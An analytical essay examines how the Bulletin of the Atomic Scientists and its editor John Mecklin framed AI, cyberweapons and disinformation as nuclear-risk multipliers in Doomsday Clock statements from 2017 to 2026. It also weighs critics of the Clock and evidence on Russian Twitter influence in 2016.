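The two arguments overlap in practice. A forged recording that fools a president could start the same war as a false signal in a warning computer. The catastrophe in Mecklin's example is still a nuclear war, so AI and cyberweapons add a new cause of an old existential threat, which makes them threat multipliers too, in the ordinary sense of the phrase. The board wrote in 2019 of "intersecting nuclear, climate, and information warfare threats", so it evidently saw no conflict between the two ideas.

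### Mecklin on AI in 2019 and 2020

In *Dealing realistically with the artificial intelligence revolution* (May 2019), Mecklin called the popular comparison between the global competition in AI and the Cold War nuclear arms race "misleading on many fronts". He wrote that AI is many technologies, with uses in classifying, optimizing and predicting, and that probably most of those uses are not military.

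AI would be harder to limit by treaty than nuclear weapons. Warheads have one purpose and inspectors can count them, but software that recognizes objects in photographs might help a doctor or guide a drone. Sharikov noted that hardly any indicators exist for comparing two countries' AI capabilities. A treaty that caps numbers would therefore have nothing obvious to count. Heather Roff, a Cambridge researcher whom Mecklin published in the same issue, added that talk of an arms race could itself push governments toward policies that make conflict more likely.

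Sharikov thought that an arms race in AI and cyberweapons might already have begun. He and Mecklin could both be right, since Mecklin was describing AI as a whole and Sharikov only a few military uses. The board also wrote mostly about military uses, so its Clock statements gave a narrower picture of AI than Mecklin did. For example, his May 2019 issue included an article by Brenda Leong, of the Future of Privacy Forum, on how governments and companies could use facial recognition to track and repress whole populations. The board didn't mention facial recognition in any of the four statements.

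That November, in an essay on why the Clock remains popular, Mecklin (2019) used stronger language, listing AI among technologies that "pose existential threats to humanity". He also mentioned "super-intelligent overlords", alongside designer plagues, in a half-joking list of subjects that might put readers off. This is the closest he came in these editorials to the idea of an AI with its own goals, and he did not argue for it.

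Mecklin (2020) was more careful in his introduction to the magazine's 75th-anniversary issue, published in December. He gave the Bulletin's usual definition of existential threats and wrote that the magazine had long counted nuclear and climate dangers among them. He grouped AI instead with new dual-use fields such as genetic engineering, robotics and neurotechnology. He didn't rule out that AI might one day become an existential threat, and he considered managing the new fields as important a challenge as the one the atomic scientists faced after Hiroshima.

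He also pointed readers to an essay in the issue by Filippa Lentzos, of King's College London, who warned that genomic technologies converging with AI and automation could lead to biological weapons that target particular groups of people or even individuals. Her example fits the intersection argument better than the cyberweapons example, because it involves a new kind of weapon rather than another route to nuclear war.

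Mecklin may have changed his mind about AI between November 2019 and December 2020. More likely, he used "existential" loosely in a general essay and strictly when he defined it. He does not argue in either text that AI could end civilization by itself, and both texts are compatible with his slight doubts of 2015.

### Launch decisions and autonomous weapons today

Several governments have since accepted the principle behind the board's 2020 demand. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the same principle in November 2024, according to the White House. Russia joined neither statement. Its absence matters because, as Sharikov recalled, the Russian military for years had a semi-automated system, the "Dead Hand", that could in theory have allowed a nuclear counterattack after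 the leadership was dead.

Both commitments are political promises without verification and concern only the decision to use the weapons. A military could keep such a promise while using AI to detect attacks and advise the person who decides, so the false warning that Sharikov feared could still occur. A binding agreement would also be harder to reach than in the Cold War, because it would have to include China too. *Averting AI Armageddon*, on the website of Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, describes how China's growing arsenal has turned a two-power nuclear order into a more volatile three-power one.

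Governments have been slow to move from discussing autonomous weapons to drafting rules for them. Sharikov reported that a UN group of experts met in 2018 and reached no consensus on such weapons, although its members broadly agreed that humans should remain the key decision makers on the battlefield. In 2023 governments gave the group a mandate to work out elements of an agreement, but did not decide whether it would be legally binding. The United States and Russia have resisted a binding treaty.

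## Objections to the framing, the replies and the evidence

Herb Lin, a board member, thought the board's description of information warfare as a threat multiplier understated the danger, while some newspaper critics thought fake news had no place in a discussion of the end of the world. Others objected to the Clock itself.

### Lin's stronger claim

Lin (2019) argued in the Bulletin that June that corruption of the information ecosystem, meaning the media, institutions and networks through which a society learns and agrees on facts, was "not just a multiplier" of nuclear and climate danger but also an existential threat "in its own right". The board's 2020 statement, published seven months later, adopted his claim that it was a "multiplier" but left out his claim that it was also an existential threat in itself.

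According to GZERO Media's *The Fake News Atom Bomb*, Lin pointed to search engines that rank answers mainly by popularity, and to data mining that helps propagandists find the people most likely to believe a particular lie. He also thought that the volume and speed of information encouraged "fast, angry, reflexive" thinking rather than reflection. He argued that people who regularly consume false information lose confidence in the institutions that govern them, and feared that this would end in a "global information dystopia", in which logic, truth and reality no longer support democratic self-government.

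GZERO Media says that, before any dystopia arrives, targeted disinformation could make wars more likely, undermine confidence in medical treatment during an epidemic, and persuade people that climate change is a hoax. But in each of these examples deception worsens another danger, which is what the board meant by a multiplier. Of the harms GZERO Media describes, only the dystopia would be a separate catastrophe.

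Whether Lin's dystopia would be existential depends on what counts as the end of civilization. Lin wrote of undermining "civilization as we know it", which would take less than ending civilization altogether. People in his dystopia could still have cities, hospitals and armies, as many societies did before the Enlightenment. Lin's best answer would be that the damage might be permanent, because people who can't agree on facts can't easily agree on how to repair their institutions. Permanent damage would be a very large loss, but echo chambers and poor search results are only evidence of damage, and Lin would need a further argument to show that nobody could reverse it.

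The label also carries a risk. Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, argues that the great powers refuse to rule out using nuclear weapons first partly because they want to keep them available against other supposed existential threats, such as bioterrorism and cyberattacks. A government that took Lin literally might add propaganda to that list. Lin did not support such a policy. *On Cyber-Enabled Information Warfare and Information Operations* (Lin and Kerr, 2017) describes these operations as hostile but not as warfare under international law. It finds "no good solutions" for countering them on a large scale in free societies, only some defenses with modest value.

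The Washington Examiner's *Doomsday Clock becomes a total joke* (2020) took the opposite view and said that no one had a serious argument for how fake news could end the world. This is a fair challenge to Lin, but it mostly doesn't apply to the board, which had blamed the 2020 move on the decay of institutions and expected any catastrophe to come from nuclear weapons or the climate.

### A judgment by experts

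Pinker makes his broader case against doomsday warnings in an essay adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He accepts that nuclear war and climate change are real threats and nowhere near solved, but he objects to adding exotic scenarios to the list. People have limited attention and anxiety, he argues, so the additions "can only dilute the sense of urgency". People also tend to judge a danger by how easily they can picture it, which makes a science fiction plot seem as likely as a real hazard. He adds that when an expert gives a probability for an event that has never happened, the figure mainly reflects the expert's own confidence.

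He worries most about fatalism. In a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries, most respondents who expected their way of life to end within a century agreed that people should focus on looking after themselves and those they love. The survey doesn't show that warnings made them think so, since gloomy people may be more inclined to believe both.

Eric Chivian (2018), a co-founder of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, replied to Pinker on the Bulletin's website. He spends much of his letter attacking Pinker's qualifications. His one substantive point is that people who don't recognize a danger will never find the means or the will to prevent it. Pinker would probably agree, because he wants governments to rank the threats and work on the worst. They disagree about whether frightening people helps, and neither offers much evidence on that.

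Pinker has also criticized the Clock directly. He finds it absurd that the hand stood farther from midnight in 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, than in the much calmer 2007. One reply is that Rabinowitch originally wanted the Clock to ignore the ups and downs of international rivalry, and the crisis lasted only about two weeks. The present board can less easily use this defense, since it moved the hand in 2017 partly because of what a new president had said.

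The physicist Lawrence Krauss, who chaired the Bulletin's Board of Sponsors from 2009 to 2018, made a related criticism in the *Wall Street Journal* in January 2020, when he wrote that it was time to retire the Clock. He largely agreed with the board's recommendations, but objected that the setting now depended on arms control talks, leaders' statements and emissions policy, on which scientists have no special authority. He suggested fixing the hand permanently at, say, five minutes to midnight, as a reminder that the world is dangerous.

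Krauss is right that the name "atomic scientists" makes the Clock's setting seem more authoritative than physics can justify. But several board members were specialists in arms control or security policy, and judging whether institutions are containing nuclear weapons requires judging policy. Newspapers would also have nothing to report each January if the hand never moved.

The Heritage Foundation's *Why the Doomsday Clock Is Wrong* (2020) attributes the Clock's advance to an "overwhelmingly liberal interpretation of world events" and accuses the Bulletin of treating the United States as the main cause of instability. The Clock's history doesn't follow party lines closely. The Bulletin moved the hand back seven minutes in 1991, under a Republican president, and forward a total of three minutes in 2012 and 2015, under a Democratic one. But the board consistently treats the loss of an arms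 control treaty as a loss of safety, and a conservative who believes the other side was cheating might disagree.

Specialists in the field disagreed about the Clock too. In February 2020 the website War on the Rocks recorded a debate titled *The Method (or Madness) of Counting the Seconds to Doomsday*. According to War on the Rocks, Benjamin Friedman of Defense Priorities and Miles Pomper of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies argued against two members of the Science and Security Board, Jon Wolfsthal and Sharon Squassoni. The host, who had said on Twitter that the exercise added little value, admitted to being a biased moderator.

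Mecklin himself replied in June 2026, as he prepared to retire. In Salon's *Risk of nuclear catastrophe is worse than ever. We can change that*, he conceded that the Clock is a metaphor and "not a scientific calculation", but called it a judgment by some of the best experts in their fields. He estimated that it explains existential risk to an audience in the high tens of millions or low hundreds of millions, and asked what else "reaches that many people".

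A large audience is a good answer to anyone who calls the Clock a mere gimmick, because the Clock's purpose is publicity. It answers Pinker less well, because it shows that people noticed the warning, and he asks what they do afterwards. Mecklin also blamed some of the public's inattention on a media environment "completely polluted" with falsehood, which is close to the board's 2019 argument.

### Slow and sudden dangers on one dial

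In *Fear and Time*, a 2015 essay for the Breakthrough Institute, Will Boisvert argued that the countdown suits nuclear war and little else. There is no single moment, for example, when it becomes too late to do anything about climate change. He also pointed out that the Clock registers only danger, so it doesn't help with choices about technologies that may also do good. Nuclear power carries some risk but reduces carbon emissions, and experiments that make viruses more transmissible might cause a pandemic or help to prevent one.

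Bronson defended the single measure by saying that it lets people ask whether humanity is safer than it used to be. In principle one dial can do this, even for very different dangers, if it shows the probability of catastrophe within a stated period, but the board has never stated the period.

Suppose, for illustration, that nuclear war has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, and that climate change can't end civilization in the next ten years but has a 10 percent chance of doing so within a hundred. The nuclear risk is then about 10 percent over ten years and about 63 percent over a hundred. If new research doubled the climate figure to 20 percent, a dial for the next century would move but one for the next decade would not. Two board members could therefore agree on every fact and still want to move the hand by different amounts because they had different periods in mind.

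The board could instead say that the Clock shows how much time remains to act. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for a very long time, so the deadline for preventing a disaster in 2100 may come decades earlier. This is probably the best argument for including climate change, but it gives midnight a second meaning. For nuclear weapons midnight is the catastrophe itself, while for climate change it would be the last chance to prevent one.

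Another objection would apply even if the Clock covered only nuclear weapons. In *Tick Tock Goes the Doomsday Clock*, Derek Johnson called the Clock a valuable marker but worried that its movements suggest there is a safe zone, perhaps at ten or twenty minutes to midnight. Johnson directed Global Zero, which campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons, and he thought no level of nuclear risk was acceptable. Someone who believes that deterrence prevents wars would disagree with him about abolition but could accept his point about the Clock.

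### Did Russian tweets change votes?

The board gave Russian interference in the 2016 election as one reason for moving the hand the following January. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) examined one part of that interference. The Internet Research Agency, an organization closely linked to the Russian government, ran accounts impersonating Americans. The researchers repeatedly surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users during the campaign and matched their answers to the posts in their feeds, looking for those by the agency.

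Eady and colleagues estimated that 32 million Americans could have seen at least one of the campaign's posts on Twitter in the eight months before the election. But 1 percent of the respondents, about 15 people, accounted for 70 percent of the exposure. In the final month, the average feed contained about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news organizations and 35 from politicians. Strong Republicans received roughly nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents did, so the posts mostly reached people who were already likely to vote for Trump.

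The researchers compared each person's opinions in April with the same person's opinions just before the election. They asked about political ideology, eight issues such as tariffs on China and a wall on the Mexican border, and how far apart the candidates seemed. People with more Russian posts in their feeds did not change their views in a meaningfully different way from people with fewer. The estimated relationships were around 0.05 standard deviations (a measure of how much answers vary from person to person). For 17 of the 18 outcomes, the researchers could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations.

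They found no effect on voting either. In their model, exposure to the posts lowered support for Trump by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90 percent interval from a fall of 1.15 points to a rise of 0.78. The top of that range is about equal to Trump's margin in Wisconsin, one of three states he won by less than a point, so the estimate alone can't quite rule out an effect large enough to matter in such a close election. Experiments on ordinary campaign advertising tend to find similarly small effects.

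The study didn't assign the posts at random, so the researchers don't treat the relationships as causal. The estimates depend heavily on a few people who saw a great many posts. Most of these people were committed Republicans, and the estimates might be different for undecided voters. The researchers examined only Twitter, and left out images, videos and the hacking of political opponents. They warned that the Russian campaign could still have damaged faith in American elections.

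The last of these limits matters most for the board's argument. In 2017 the board feared that deception had corrupted what voters knew, and the Twitter results make it less likely that this part of the Russian campaign changed many votes. From 2018 on, the board's main concern was trust in institutions, which Eady and colleagues did not test. By 2019 the board also blamed national leaders. The researchers used posts by American politicians as a benchmark for the Russian ones, and did not measure the effect of any false statements in them.

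The posts also date from 2016, before propagandists could use chatbots to argue with voters individually or make convincing fake videos in minutes. Evidence that a few crude posts a day had little effect is a poor guide to how well these newer methods would work.

### From voters to a nuclear crisis

Even a perfect study of voters would not show how much a lie could matter in a nuclear crisis, which is the most dangerous case. Millions of people decide an election, so a lie that persuades very few of them has little effect, but in a nuclear crisis a lie might need to persuade only one person. An average effect close to zero is compatible with cases like that of Khawaja Asif, the Pakistani defense minister who responded to a fabricated Israeli threat by making a real threat against Israel.

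Experiments with deepfakes have a similar problem. Researchers can show volunteers a forged video of a president ordering a strike and count how many believe it. But real leaders, unlike the volunteers, have intelligence agencies to check the video and a rival's history to consider. They also have far more reason to panic, because they could lose a city if they wait too long. The results could therefore overstate the danger or understate it.

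India and Pakistan fought for 88 hours in May 2025, using drones and missiles against each other for the first time. In its January 2026 statement, the Bulletin reported that "nuclear brinkmanship and disinformation campaigns" accompanied the fighting. The two governments still reached a ceasefire. Disinformation during a clash between nuclear powers therefore does not automatically lead to nuclear war, but one case does not prove that the risk is low. The board did not identify any decision that a false report had changed.

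### AI in the statements from 2021 to 2026

The board kept the Clock at 100 seconds in 2021 and 2022. In its January 2021 statement, published during the COVID-19 pandemic, it told national leaders to do "a far better job of countering disinformation" if humanity was to avoid an existential catastrophe. In 2023 it moved the hand to 90 seconds, largely because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In 2024 it left the hand there and still treated existential risk from AI as disputed. In 2025 it moved the hand to 89 seconds, and its concerns included the growing use of AI on the battlefield and on social media.

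AI has a much larger place in the 2026 statement, which set the Clock at 85 seconds to midnight. In the opening paragraph, the board listed "the potential threat of artificial intelligence" beside nuclear war, climate change and the misuse of biotechnology, followed by "and other apocalyptic dangers". Read alone, that paragraph presents AI as a danger in its own right.

The board's explanations are more restrained. It described three main ways in which AI could contribute to a catastrophe:

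- People could use AI to design pathogens against which humans have no effective defense.
- Armed forces could rely too heavily on AI when deciding to use weapons, especially nuclear ones.
- AI-generated falsehoods could make it harder for societies to deal with nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

In each case AI makes another danger more likely or harder to manage, so the board still mostly described it as a threat multiplier, though it didn't use the phrase. The third case repeats the board's 2020 argument about information warfare, with a new tool. As in its statements of 2017 to 2020, the board did not discuss an AI system that escapes human control or pursues its own goals. It mentioned that language models tend to "hallucinate", or make things up, and that depending on "black-box systems" is dangerous, but both are problems of people trusting unreliable machines.

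In the same statement, the board was willing to call a hypothetical technology, "mirror life", a potential existential threat to all life on Earth. Mirror life would consist of laboratory-made cells built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary organisms, and nobody has yet made such a cell. The board relied on an assessment by 38 scientists from nine countries, who had explained how mirror cells might evade immune systems and predators and spread through ecosystems. The board set out no comparable path for AI acting alone. Its members may still disagree about whether one exists, as they did in 2015.

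Pinker rejected the idea of AI annihilating humanity as a modern version of the Y2K bug, the software fault that many people wrongly expected to cause disasters on January 1, 2000. The board doesn't claim that AI will annihilate humanity, so his argument doesn't address its actual concerns about AI. Boisvert's essay is more relevant to them. In 2015 he thought it implausible that genetic engineers would invent something worse than existing diseases, because they didn't know how to design a deadly pathogen. In 2026 the board reported that AI models trained on genomes could design new, working viruses. A working virus isn't necessarily dangerous, but AI is reducing the ignorance on which Boisvert based his argument.

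The board's recommendations also came to address the dangers it warned about. In 2026, unlike in 2020, the board asked the United States, Russia and China to discuss guidelines for military AI, particularly in nuclear command and control, and called for cooperation to reduce the chance that anyone uses AI to create biological threats. It noted that the head of US Strategic Command had said a human would always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, but that AI might become part of the systems that inform that decision.

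Mecklin's 2026 interview with Salon is consistent with this account. He placed AI in a "grab bag of disruptive technologies" with biology and some uses of nanotechnology, and said that the Bulletin covers any technology that could threaten civilization. He spoke of threats that "intersect", as he had in his 2018 editorial.

In 2019 Mecklin had called the comparison between AI competition and the nuclear arms race misleading. Now he said that the United States and China were "very stupidly" in an arms race over AI, and that smart leaders would negotiate a way to make it less expensive and dangerous. He didn't explain the change or say whether he meant weapons, economic power or the technology as a whole. When the interviewer brought up Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the idea that AI could take over the world, Mecklin turned to the American defense budget.
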